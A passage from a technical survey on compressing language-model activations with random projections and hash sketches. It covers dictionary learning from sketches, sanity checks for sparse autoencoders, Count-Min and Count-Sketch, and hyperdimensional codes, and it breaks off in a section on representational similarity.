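A random projection barely distorts the circle. In a sketch of 512 numbers, it becomes an ellipse whose long axis is typically about 5% longer than the short one. Interference from other features causes much larger errors. If the circle has radius 1 and 50 other features are active, the error in the angle is about 6° at full width and 18° in the sketch. Neighbouring months are 30° apart, so choosing the nearest month is wrong about 2% of the time at full width and 41% in the sketch. Opposite months are still easy to tell apart. Anyone who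 knows the plane could identify the season from the sketch, but not reliably the month.

General theorems cover manifolds, which are smooth shapes, such as curves and surfaces, that look flat at small scales. In *Random Projections of Smooth Manifolds*, Baraniuk and Wakin (2009) proved that a random projection preserves all distances between points on a manifold to within a fraction ε if r is large enough. The required r is proportional to the manifold's dimension (1 for a curve, 2 for a surface) and to 1/ε². It also grows with the logarithm of a quantity that includes the manifold's volume, its curvature and the width of the layer. The proof applies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to a fine grid of points covering the manifold, then uses smoothness to control the distances in between.

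Volume and curvature in this sense are hard to compute, so the theorem is difficult to compare with measurements. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, studied randomly generated smooth manifolds instead. They derived approximate, computable bounds on the required r and compared them with simulations. These bounds were several orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones.

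Both results cover only points on a single manifold. In superposition, an activation is the sum of a point on the circle and many other features, so a sketch with enough dimensions to preserve the circle can still have far too few to read a position on it. If 50 ordinary features are active at a time, the set of all possible activations consists of about e⁴⁰⁶ flat pieces of 50 dimensions each. Preserving distances across all of them takes r of order k log(m/k), as sparse decoding does, even though each feature is simple on its own.

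There is good evidence that small networks use such shapes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network that learned the relative positions of pairs of US cities. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it hadn't seen, with an R² of 0.98. Deleting everything in the embedding except the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, whereas deleting only those directions reduced it to 22.4%. The network thus relied mainly on a feature with two continuous values. Vompa cites work that found numbers arranged on a helix in language models, and Shi and colleagues mention other quantities that vary along curves. They caution that these findings don't show how common such features are.

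A circle in a plot can also be made up of separate features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found the twelve months arranged in a circle in the word-list network, where each month could be present or absent. They formed a circle because neighbouring months often occur together in the text. If their directions lay entirely in one plane, January and July would cancel when both were present. But a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so their directions must also differ outside the plane of the plot. Keeping only the two plotted dimensions would create collisions that the layer doesn't have.

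## Learning feature directions from sketches alone

The decoders in the previous sections start from a known dictionary A. Someone who has only the stored sketches and the seed for S would have to learn which features the layer represents from the sketches themselves. If every sketch used the same S, they can learn at most the projected dictionary SA, and recovering A from SA requires further information.

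### Two alternating steps

Dictionary learning searches for directions and sparse feature values that together reproduce the data. Most algorithms start from a guess and alternate between two steps:

1. Keep the directions fixed and find a short list of active features for each vector, for instance by orthogonal matching pursuit.
2. Keep the lists fixed and adjust the directions to reduce the remaining error.

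K-SVD, a standard algorithm, updates one direction at a time. It takes the vectors in which that feature is active, subtracts the contributions of all other features and fits the direction to what remains. An SAE trains its encoder and decoder together by gradient descent, and replaces the search in step 1 with a single pass through the encoder. Either method can settle on a wrong answer, because errors in the directions cause errors in the lists of active features, and vice versa. Even a perfect result doesn't determine the order or scale of the features, because the reconstructed vectors stay the same if the features are reordered, or if a direction is doubled and its values are halved.

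The same algorithms learn SA when the data are sketches. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that this solution is unique under much the same conditions as Peng and colleagues set for full activations. Their theorem for random data requires k + 1 examples of every possible set of k features, which comes to about 10¹⁷⁸ tokens in the running example. The theorem therefore shows that the sketches can determine SA in principle, but not how much data a practical algorithm needs.

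### What one fixed matrix hides

A sketching matrix S with 512 rows and 4,096 columns maps a subspace of at least 3,584 dimensions to zero. Adding any vector from this subspace to a feature direction leaves every sketch unchanged, so infinitely many dictionaries fit the sketches as well as A does, and collecting more data with the same S doesn't narrow them down.

The natural estimate of a feature direction is the shortest vector that S maps to the direction's sketch. This vector is the projection of the true direction onto the row space of S, so its cosine with the true direction is about √(r/d), or 0.35. Because the true direction has length 1, we can calculate the length of the missing component, but not its direction.

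Many uses don't need the hidden part. SA is enough to detect the learned features in any other sketch made with the same S, and to compare them with known directions after projecting those with S. The full direction matters for intervening in the model, because adding only the visible part to an activation would mostly move it in the wrong direction.

Assumptions about A can also supply the information that the sketches lose. *Blind Compressed Sensing* (Gleichman and Eldar, 2010) suggests three alternative constraints on the unknown directions, each of which makes the solution unique under certain conditions. *Compressed Factorization* (Sharan, Tai and colleagues, 2017) assumes that each direction has only a few nonzero coordinates. Adding a vector that S sends to zero would normally make a direction less sparse, so one fixed S can be enough. The method first factorises the sketches into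 projected directions and values, then uses basis pursuit to recover each full-width direction from its projection.

For m directions with s nonzero coordinates each, they prove that the correct factorisation remains the sparsest, with high probability, when the sketch dimension is of order (m + s) log d. The proof assumes that S is a sparse matrix of zeros and ones, and that the directions' nonzero coordinates are in random positions. Any competing factorisation has to mix several projected directions, and the mixture has more nonzero entries than the originals. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the sparsest factorisation, and finding it can be computationally hard even without compression.

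Sharan and colleagues searched gene-expression data for ten patterns shared by many tissue samples. On 435 leukaemia samples of 54,675 measurements each, their method took about 62 seconds, while reconstructing every sample before factorising took 918 seconds. At compression ratios above three, its error was also lower, probably because the patterns were sparser than the samples and so easier to reconstruct.

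This method doesn't work for superposition, because the sketch must have more numbers than there are features. The running example would need a sketch of more than 65,536 numbers, sixteen times the width of the layer. There is also no reason to expect its feature directions to be sparse, since random directions use all 4,096 coordinates.

### Several projection matrices

Suppose each block of tokens has its own projection matrix. If one matrix sends a vector to zero, another usually won't. Since all blocks share the same A, their sketches together can determine A.

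Pourkamali-Anaraki, Becker and Hughes (2015), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections*, adapt K-SVD to this setting. For each token t, write Sₜ for the matrix of its block and let eₜ be the part of the sketch that remains after subtracting the contributions of all features except i. If xₜ is the value of feature i on that token, its direction should satisfy eₜ ≈ xₜSₜaᵢ. Least squares over all tokens where the feature is active gives

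(Σₜ xₜ² SₜᵀSₜ) aᵢ = Σₜ xₜ Sₜᵀeₜ

With a single S, the matrix on the left has rank 512 and can't be inverted. Eight blocks are enough to reach the full rank of 4,096, but if they were independent Gaussian matrices, the matrix on the left would be close to singular and some parts of the solution would be very sensitive to noise. Using more blocks avoids this, as does cutting one random rotation of the activation space into eight slices of 512 rows. Either way, each token is still stored as only 512 numbers.

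Pourkamali-Anaraki and colleagues prove a guarantee only for a special case, in which every vector is one cluster centre plus noise and the algorithm is given each vector's cluster. As the number of different projections grows, the matrix on the left, suitably scaled, approaches the identity, and the right side approaches the cluster centre. One number per vector is sufficient if there are enough vectors. With Gaussian matrices and the sizes in the example, their bound requires about 80,000 vectors per cluster, each with its own matrix, to bring the scaled matrix on the left within 10% of the identity with 99% probability. Without noise, solving the equation gives the exact centre as soon as the matrix on the left can be inverted, even if the scaled matrix is far from the identity.

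The experiment used 50,000 artificial vectors of width 1,000, each a combination of three out of 15 directions plus a little noise. The vectors came in 250 blocks, and each sketch had 100 numbers. The method eventually recovered the directions with high accuracy, even when each projection matrix had only about 33 nonzero entries in total. But 15 random directions in 1,000 dimensions hardly overlap, so the experiment gives little evidence about a crowded layer, where finding the active features is the hard part.

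Using several matrices also loses some of the benefits of a fixed S. A probe trained on one block's sketches doesn't work on another's, and sketches from different blocks can't be averaged or subtracted. An engineer could use a single S for most tokens and other matrices for a smaller set.

### A sample of full activations

Another way to estimate A is to keep a sample of full activations. We can learn SA from the sketches, use it to find the feature values for the sampled tokens, and regress the full activations on those values by least squares. Each feature's coefficients estimate its full-width direction.

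Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with photographs. They used a Gaussian matrix to project each patch of 16 by 16 pixels to 128 numbers, half the original count, and learned a dictionary from the projected patches. The learned directions looked like noise, but correlating the feature values with the original patches produced the same small striped patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed photographs.

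If the feature values are correct, a small sample of full activations can be enough to learn the feature directions. To estimate aᵢ, average the activations in which feature i is active and subtract the overall average. The result is aᵢ plus an error from the other 49 active features. With n such activations, the error has a squared length of about 49/n, so 450 of them give a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction. In the running example, each feature is active in one token in 1,311, so a sample of about 590,000 tokens contains enough activations for a typical feature. That sample takes up 4.8 gigabytes, compared with 8.2 terabytes for a billion full activations. Least squares on all features at once needs even fewer tokens, because it removes the error from the other features instead of averaging it out.

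Errors in the feature values are a bigger problem than sample size, because they don't average out. A decoder wrongly reports feature i as active when the sketches of the other active features add up to something close to Saᵢ. Averaging over these tokens pulls the estimate towards the part of aᵢ that S keeps, so the estimate of the part that S discards is too small.

Schnass and Teixeira's algorithm uses sketches only to choose the k most active features, by comparing sketches of the data with sketches of the current directions. It then updates the directions with the full activations, so it saves computation but not storage. It draws a new projection in every round. Schnass and Teixeira prove that the algorithm converges if the starting directions are close to the true ones and the sketch dimension is of order k log⁴k log³m. Ignoring the unknown constant, that is about 16 million in the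 running example, so the proof offers no guarantee there.

The algorithm did far better than this in tests that started from random directions. With 1,536 true directions in 1,024 dimensions and 16 active at a time, it recovered at least 90% of the directions at a compression ratio of five, using a cosine transform as the projection. With four active at a time, it did so at a ratio of ten. In the 16-active case, compressing by a factor of 2.5 cut the time needed to recover 99% of the directions from 18.4 hours to 9.0.

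Compression also often reduced the number of rounds needed, and sometimes slightly increased the number of directions recovered. Using a new projection each round may explain part of this, since two features that match by accident in one round are unlikely to match again in the next. Someone who has stored only sketches made with one fixed S can't get this benefit.

### SAEs on data with known features

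Whether SAEs could learn SA in practice depends on how well they recover features from crowded vectors. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. A projection with orthonormal rows turns random directions into random directions, so the experiment also tests how well SAEs learn SA from a sketch of 100 numbers.

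The experiment used four kinds of SAE, each trained with the correct number of directions and the correct average number of active features. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for every input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more coefficients than others. JumpReLU sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups. The recovery score for each true direction is its largest cosine with any learned direction.

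When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

TopK's success is encouraging for sketches because the data were so crowded. Even with the true directions, taking the 20 highest linear readings would identify only about a third of the active features, compared with 22 out of 50 in the running example's sketch. By the formula from the section on listing active features, basis pursuit would need about 135 numbers to find a typical list, but these vectors have only 100. An SAE can therefore learn the directions from many inputs even if no available decoder can reliably list the active features in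 any one input.

The results were worse when features had unequal frequencies, which is more realistic. Korznikov and colleagues used frequencies ranging from about one input in 316,000 to one in 16. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%, so an SAE can capture most feature occurrences in a layer and still miss most of the features.

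Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of one another. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated artificial features, TopK was again the best of the four. With 100 features per input, its average recovery score was 0.83, compared with 0.50 or less for the others.

Explained variance is an even weaker sign of success in a sketch than at full width. Suppose matching pursuit approximates each vector with 50 directions chosen from 65,536 random ones unrelated to the data. The chosen directions account for roughly a sixth of the squared length at a width of 4,096, but roughly 80% in a sketch of 512 numbers. In the sketch, the best of so many directions has a cosine of about 0.2 with any vector, so each step removes 3% or 4% of what is left. On the artificial data above, the same method would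 explain about 90%, more than the trained SAEs did.

### Scores that random directions also reach

Nobody knows the true feature directions in real activations, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept one part at or near its random starting values. They trained both kinds on 500 million tokens, mostly with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12.

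| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of one-feature probes | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

(A one-feature probe predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from one SAE coefficient, and guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing coefficients alters one fact about a subject and leaves others alone.)

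Korznikov and colleagues also asked a language model to describe what each SAE feature responds to, then tested whether another copy of the model could predict from the description when the feature is active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the version whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88. They conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and stress that they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves.

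The baselines are only partly random. If the directions are fixed, the encoder can still learn when to activate each feature, and if the encoder is fixed, training can still change the directions. The fixed directions in the table also came from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they tended to lie along directions in which the activations vary a lot. In the second row, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature direction, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in a layer of this width would typically reach about 0.09.

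The fully trained SAEs also usually did better: across two models and three layers, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 on one-feature probes and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs had little advantage over their baselines on real activations, and infer that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the setup was simplified. But if these scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has found meaningful features, TopK may have found them in real activations too.

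Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then scored the features with automatic descriptions. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random models were similar. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance.

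A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the input token. Many of the SAE features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Unlike the description scores, this measure separated trained models from random ones, because the spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones.

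Trained and random models are not always similar. The gap between them was larger in small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. In another study they cite, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones.

Sketches are likely to have the same problem as random networks. The identity of the current token is probably a strong signal in many layers, so it should survive a random projection better than rarer or weaker features. An SAE trained on sketches could learn thousands of easily described single-token features and miss everything the model computed from the context. Comparing how widely its features' activations spread over different tokens with the same measure for an SAE trained on a sample of full activations would help detect this.

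### Planting known features

A more direct check is to add artificial features to the real data and see whether the learning procedure finds them. Because S is linear, adding a vector b to an activation adds Sb to its sketch. Anyone with the seed for S can therefore plant features in existing sketches, as long as the sketches store numbers and not only signs.

1. Draw 200 random unit vectors of width 4,096. Plant 100 and hold back the rest for comparison.
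2. Give each planted vector a strength and a frequency, choose its tokens at random, and add the strength times Sb to their sketches.
3. Train the SAE, or run any other learning algorithm, on the altered sketches.
4. For each of the 200 vectors, find the largest cosine between Sb and any learned direction.
5. For planted vectors with a good match, compare the tokens on which the matching feature is active with the tokens chosen in step 2.

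With 65,536 learned directions and 512 numbers per sketch, the held-back vectors should score about 0.19 by chance. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the 100 planted features add an average of only 0.6 active features per token, so they barely disturb the rest. Even the rarest planted feature would occur about 3,200 times in a billion tokens. Plotting recovery against strength and frequency shows roughly which real features the procedure is likely to miss.

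If the aim is to recover full-width directions, the same features must also be added to the stored sample of full activations. The last comparison is then between b and its full-width estimate. A method that returned only the visible part of b would score about 0.35.

Random, independent features are easier to find than many real ones. If the procedure misses them, it will probably also miss real features of the same strength and frequency. If it finds them, it may still miss features that have similar directions or usually occur on the same tokens. Planting pairs of such features makes the check harder and more realistic.

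Planting features in the data shows which ones a procedure misses, but not how many of the other directions it learns are spurious. To estimate that number, one can run the procedure on random vectors that have the same covariance as the sketches but no sparse features. If directions learned from these vectors score as high as those learned from the real sketches, the scores are not evidence that the latter are features.

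## Sketching the list of features instead of the activation

In the running example, a linear readout of the full activation with the correct dictionary gives only 0.2 false positives per input. Most errors appear after S has reduced the activation to 512 numbers. Anyone who can run an SAE or another decoder on every activation can instead extract the list of active features at full width and then compress the list.

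The list is a vector with 65,536 entries, 50 of them nonzero. The simplest way to compress it is to write down the nonzero entries. With two bytes for each feature's index and two for its value, this takes 200 bytes and loses nothing. A sketch of 512 two-byte numbers takes 1,024 bytes, so a hash sketch is a poor way to store single tokens. But written lists vary in length, and they grow when we add many of them together. A hash sketch has a fixed length, and adding two sketches gives the sketch of the combined list. This makes it useful for totals over many tokens and for networks that expect a fixed number of inputs.

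### Count-Min

Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2003), in *An Improved Data Stream Summary*, introduced the Count-Min sketch for streams such as internet traffic, where a computer must count more kinds of item than it has room for. Applied to features, it works as follows:

1. Set up t rows of q counters, all at zero. Give each row its own hash function, a fixed rule that assigns every feature to one counter in the row as if at random.
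2. For each active feature, add its value to its counter in every row.
3. To read a feature, look up its counter in every row and take the smallest.

Each of a feature's counters contains the feature's own value plus the values of any other features that share that counter. Most SAEs produce no negative coefficients, so a counter can be too high but never too low, and the smallest one is closest to the feature's true value.

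Take 8 rows of 64 counters, or 512 numbers. In any one row, the chance that none of the 50 active features shares a counter with a given absent feature is (63/64)⁵⁰, or 0.455. The sketch falsely reports the absent feature only if others occupy its counters in all eight rows:

(1 − (63/64)⁵⁰)⁸ = 0.545⁸ ≈ 0.8%

The hash sketch gives about 510 false positives per input, compared with about 3,600 for the linear readout of an equally long random projection. It detects every active feature and returns the exact value for 99.3% of them.

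| Rows × counters per row | Total numbers | False positives per input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256 | 512 | 2,070 |
| 4 × 128 | 512 | 725 |
| 8 × 64 | 512 | 510 |
| 16 × 32 | 512 | 1,690 |
| 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 16 × 64 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 16 × 128 | 2,048 | 0.001 |

For a fixed number of counters, more rows give more chances of a clean counter but make each row shorter and more crowded. The best balance leaves about half the counters empty. At that balance, every 240 additional counters reduce false positives tenfold. About 1,630 counters are enough to avoid any false positive in 99% of inputs, whereas the linear readout needs about 5,240 dimensions.

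The improvement comes from taking the minimum of a feature's eight counters. If we instead average them and subtract the expected contamination, we get a linear readout of the same sketch, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.31, the same as for a random projection. Extracting the list of features first lets us take the minimum, but it wouldn't help a linear readout.

A sparse decoder could remove many of the 510 false positives, because it would search only the 560 reported features instead of all 65,536. By the formula from the section on listing active features, basis pursuit needs about 170 random measurements to find 50 active features among 560. The sketch has about 280 occupied counters, so the decoder should often succeed, although hashed counters aren't the Gaussian measurements that the formula assumes.

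Cormode and Muthukrishnan's error bound covers lists with any nonnegative values. Write |x|₁ for the sum of the values. Other features add at most |x|₁/q to a counter on average, so by Markov's inequality they add more than e times that with probability at most 1/e. The rows are independent, and the minimum is too high only if every row is. Hence

reading of feature i ≤ xᵢ + (e/q)|x|₁

with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ. For 8 rows of 64 counters, this limits the error to 2.1 with 99.97% probability. Since the features have size 1, the bound is almost useless here. It ignores the fact that most readings have no error at all.

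### Count-Sketch

*Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams*, by Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton, had earlier introduced the Count-Sketch, which also multiplies each value by a random sign. A second hash function chooses the sign for each feature in each row. The reader multiplies the counter by the same sign, which restores the feature's own value but leaves the other features' values in that counter with random signs. Contamination can then make a reading too high or too low, so the reader takes the median of the readings from all the rows.

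This method also works for negative values, and its error grows with the length of the list vector, |x|, instead of the sum |x|₁ (7.1 instead of 50 in the example). But it needs on the order of 1/ε² counters per row for an error of ε|x|, while Count-Min needs e/ε to keep the error below ε|x|₁.

For the running example, Count-Min works much better than Count-Sketch. A Count-Sketch with 7 rows of 73 counters (an odd number of rows gives a single middle value) has about 3,000 false positives and misses two active features. Count-Min's minimum is right if the feature avoids collisions with other active features in just one row, but Count-Sketch's median usually needs about half the rows to be free of collisions.

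The comparison changes if the extractor also returns many tiny coefficients. Suppose 5,000 more features each have the value 0.01. They add about 0.78 to every counter in a Count-Min row of 64, nearly as much as a real feature. In a Count-Sketch, the signs cancel most of this, leaving noise of about 0.09. Setting tiny coefficients to zero before sketching avoids the problem in both sketches.

### Why hashing doesn't help a dense activation

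An activation has 4,096 coordinates, nearly all of them nonzero and about half of them negative. In a row of 64 counters, each counter combines 64 coordinates on average. A typical coordinate in the running example has size 0.11, and the others in its counter add noise of about 0.88. Every row has this problem, so taking the median across rows can't select an accurate reading. The minimum isn't even an upper bound, because some of the values are negative.

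Reading single coordinates wouldn't be enough anyway, because a feature direction uses all 4,096 of them. Reading a feature from the sketch therefore takes an inner product over all 512 counters. With random signs and a suitable scale, taking the Count-Sketch of an activation amounts to applying the sparse sign matrix from the section on random projections, with one block per row. It works as well as other random projections and has the same interference of about 0.31.

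### Totals over many tokens

A sketch is more useful for counting pairs of features than single features. Over a billion tokens, 65,536 ordinary counters can count single features exactly, but there are 2.1 billion possible pairs, and each token with 50 active features contributes 1,225 of them. Pair counts show which features occur together, which affects both how training arranges the feature directions and how well a readout works.

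Suppose we want to find pairs that occur in at least 1% of tokens, or ten million times, and accept an error of one million. By the bound above, Count-Min needs 3.3 million counters per row. With 22 rows, we can expect fewer than one of the 2.1 billion pairs to exceed this error. The total is 73 million counters, about 1/29 as many as exact counting needs. If features were independent, a typical pair would occur only about 600 times, so pairs above the threshold would stand out.

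A sketch can estimate the count for a given pair, but it doesn't store a list of pairs to check. Cormode and Muthukrishnan solve this by reading the estimate after every update and keeping a short list of items whose estimates exceed the threshold. Because Count-Min never underestimates, this list can't omit a frequent pair.

### Neural networks that read hash sketches

A small neural network can do the reading itself. The construction by Daniely and colleagues keeps one bit per counter, which is 1 if any active feature falls there. A feature then counts as present if its bits in all t rows are 1. One ReLU can check this by computing

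ReLU(sum of the feature's t bits − (t − 1))

which is 1 if all the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A second layer multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up. With s hidden units, the network can therefore compute any weighted sum of s features.

Daniely and colleagues use ln(s/δ) rows. Each row has ek counters, which keeps the chance of a collision in that row below 1/e. For any given input, the network's output is then exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of hash functions. If the weighted sum involves all m features, the sketch's size is of order k log(m/δ). In the example, with δ = 1%, the sketch has 16 rows of 136 bits, or 272 bytes.

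The same construction also handles combinations of features, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog". One ReLU can check the bits of both features at once, so combinations require only slightly more rows. According to Daniely and colleagues, earlier methods that preserve products of p features need at least kᵖ numbers, where k is the number of active features. With 50 active features, products of three need at least 125,000 numbers.

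They also describe a sketch of only 2k + 1 numbers that never fails. It stores the coefficients of a polynomial that equals 1 at every active feature's number and is at most −k at every absent feature's number, so applying a ReLU to the polynomial's value gives exactly 1 for active features and 0 for absent ones. With 50 active features, the sketch has 101 numbers, but one of them would typically have about 440 digits. The number of entries in a sketch therefore means little unless we also limit their precision. This sketch isn't linear either, so adding two such sketches doesn't combine their lists of features.

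Using several hash functions clearly helped in the tests on artificial data from the section on detecting one feature. When the targets were weighted sums, six hash functions gave a squared error of 0.041 with 1,000 numbers per sketch and 0.022 with 3,000, compared with 0.089 and 0.029 for the Gaussian projection. A single hash function did about as well as the Gaussian projection. When the targets also involved products of features, six hash functions did slightly better with 1,000 numbers than the Gaussian projection did with 3,000.

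Even the error of 0.022 is well above the 0.0025 caused by noise in the targets. Collisions can't explain the difference, because a sketch with six rows of 500 counters gives a false positive for fewer than one absent feature in a million. Training therefore failed to find a network as good as the one the theorem describes. Daniely and colleagues leave open how much sketching makes such networks harder to train.

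They also classified news articles by the words they contained. On the Reuters collection, which has about 113,000 different words and mostly fewer than 120 per article, networks with sketched inputs were as accurate as networks with the original inputs and had fewer parameters. On 680,000 articles from another collection, the networks with sketched inputs were smaller but slightly less accurate. These tests support only the sketching step, because a program can list an article's words without error, but an SAE's list of features can be wrong.

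### Sums of random codewords

In hyperdimensional computing, each symbol is assigned a long random vector, its codeword, and a set of symbols is represented by the sum of their codewords. If the symbols are features, this sum is a deliberately constructed activation in superposition. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) proved capacity results for these sums six years before Garg and colleagues and Vompa published theirs for neural networks. The upper bounds are the same in both fields, and so are their constants when the codewords consist of random signs. Order k² log m dimensions are enough for every set of k symbols, and order k log m are enough for any one fixed set.

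Hash sketches belong to the same family. Thomas and colleagues note that if each codeword is all zeros except for a few ones, taking the maximum in each position across codewords gives a Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. The one-bit version of Count-Min is a Bloom filter with its bits divided into rows.

Dense codewords can also produce one-bit sketches. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) analyses a version that adds codewords of random signs and keeps only the sign of each total. With 512 bits and 50 active features, a threshold halfway between the average readings for present and absent features gives about 6,700 false positives and misses five active features. A Bloom filter with 8 rows of 64 bits gives 510 false positives and misses none.

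Dense codewords are more useful for comparing two lists without decoding either. If each codeword has length 1, the inner product of the two lists' codeword sums estimates how many features they share. For two lists of 50 features and sketches of 512 numbers, the typical error is about 2.2. This is accurate enough to distinguish lists that share half their features from unrelated lists, but not to count the shared features exactly. Clarkson and colleagues prove that getting the exact count by rounding takes a sketch dimension proportional to the product of the two list sizes, here 2,500, times a logarithm.

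A sum can also record the order of several tokens if each codeword's entries are shifted by its token's position in the text. However, all the tokens share the sum's capacity. Ten tokens with 50 active features each put 500 codewords into one sum, and in 512 dimensions the noise in each reading is then about as large as the signal.

### Recursive sketches

Ghazi, Panigrahy and Wang (2019), in *Recursive Sketches for Modular Deep Learning*, replace the single number for each feature with a vector. They assume that the network consists of modules, each of which detects one kind of object, such as a cat or an edge, and outputs a vector of the object's attributes. Each module has its own random matrix, which we can think of as a rotation. In the simplest version, the sketch is a weighted sum of the rotated attribute vectors:

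y = w₁R₁x₁ + w₂R₂x₂ + …

The weights add up to 1 and measure how important each object was to the network's output. We recover the cat's attributes by multiplying y by the transpose of the cat module's matrix and dividing by the cat's weight. This undoes the cat's rotation but leaves every other object's vector pointing in a random direction. With 50 equally important objects and 512 numbers, the noise in each attribute is √(49/512), or 0.31, the same as the interference in the running example. Panigrahy (2019) notes in *How does the Mind store Information?* that when each module outputs a single number, the sketch is an ordinary sum of random vectors, which sparse recovery can decode.

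The full version stores three things for each object:

- its attribute vector, rotated by one of the module's matrices
- a fixed marker vector, rotated by another, which makes it possible to count the module's objects
- the sketches of the objects from which the module computed it

The sketch of a cat therefore contains sketches of its edges. When combining sketches, the method averages each one with a randomly rotated copy. The unrotated part lets a reader recover the sum of all objects from one module, and the rotated part lets a reader pick out a single object by its position.

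The final sketch lets a reader estimate an object's attributes, the number of objects from a module, and the sum of those objects' attributes. Two sketches have a large inner product if the same module contributed important objects to both. If someone deletes part of a sketch and remembers which part, these estimates and comparisons still work, but they are noisier.

The errors are of order 1/(w√r), ignoring logarithms, where r is the number of entries in the sketch and w is the product of the weights on the path from the object to the output. If an edge contributes 10% to a cat and the cat contributes 50% to the output, w is 5%. With 512 entries, the formula gives an error of 0.88 for the edge's attributes, which is close to the maximum attribute value of 1. The formula also omits a factor that grows with depth, so a sketch of this size can describe only the most important objects.

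The results assume that whoever decodes the sketch knows the matrices, that someone has recorded which objects fed into which, and that all objects from one module are the same number of steps from the output. The sketch must be at least as long as any attribute vector. Above all, the modules must already detect the objects. Panigrahy calls modularity "a major assumption", because today's networks are far from modular, and suggests treating each layer as a module. Ghazi and colleagues prove their claims and leave the main applications to future work.

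Ghazi and colleagues also prove that someone without the matrices can learn them from enough sketches. They design the matrices for this purpose, with sparse columns made of blocks that contain an identifying code. The learner can read the code wherever one column dominates a block of the sketch. Learning feature directions in a trained layer is much harder, because nobody chose those directions to be easy to find.

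### What the extractor misses

All these methods start from a list of features, so the sketch keeps every error the extractor made, such as an SAE splitting one feature into three or reporting a feature that isn't there. Missed features are a more serious problem, since even the best SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' tests recovered only 43% of features with unequal frequencies. A feature without a direction in the SAE has no entry in the list, so no later analysis can look it up, however long the sketch is. Someone who sketched the activation instead can still test a direction that nobody knew about at the time.

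Extraction also takes more computation. A single pass through an SAE encoder with 65,536 features takes 268 million multiplications per token, 128 times as many as a Gaussian sketch. The lists can be combined only if they all come from the same SAE, because another SAE would number its features differently.

Storing both the written list and a sketch of the activation takes 1,224 bytes per token instead of 1,024, but the list can be used to reduce the noise in the sketch. Because S is linear, we can multiply the SAE's directions by S, weight them by the listed values, and subtract their sum from the sketch. This leaves a sketch of the part of the activation that the SAE failed to explain. If that part has 30% of the activation's squared length, as for the single-pass SAE on CLIP, the noise in a reading falls from 0.313 to about 0.17. A missed feature of size 1 would then be nearly six standard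 deviations above zero instead of about three, provided the SAE hasn't already attributed part of it to other features.

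## Comparing models and runs by their compressed activations

Subtracting one sketch from another made with the same matrix S gives S(h − h′), the sketch of the difference between the two activations, so whatever they share cancels. If a model processes the same text before and after some change, the length of the sketched difference shows how much the change affected the layer, with a typical error of about 3% at r = 512. This method doesn't require knowing the feature directions.

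Subtracting one set of activations from another is meaningless when they come from different models or were compressed with different projection matrices, because their coordinates don't correspond. Researchers then use similarity scores that don't require matching coordinates. In superposition, these scores depend on both which features each layer has and how it packs them.

### What similarity scores measure

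Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the inner product between a model's activations for every pair of inputs, does the same for a second model, and correlates the two lists. Some versions use distances or rank correlations. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each model's average activation, then takes the cosine similarity between the two tables of inner products, which include each activation's inner product with itself.

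Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*, calculate both scores for two layers with the same m features. Let the first layer give feature i the direction aᵢ and the second layer give it bᵢ. For two inputs with feature values x and x′, the inner product in the first layer is

⟨h, h′⟩ = Σᵢⱼ xᵢx′ⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩

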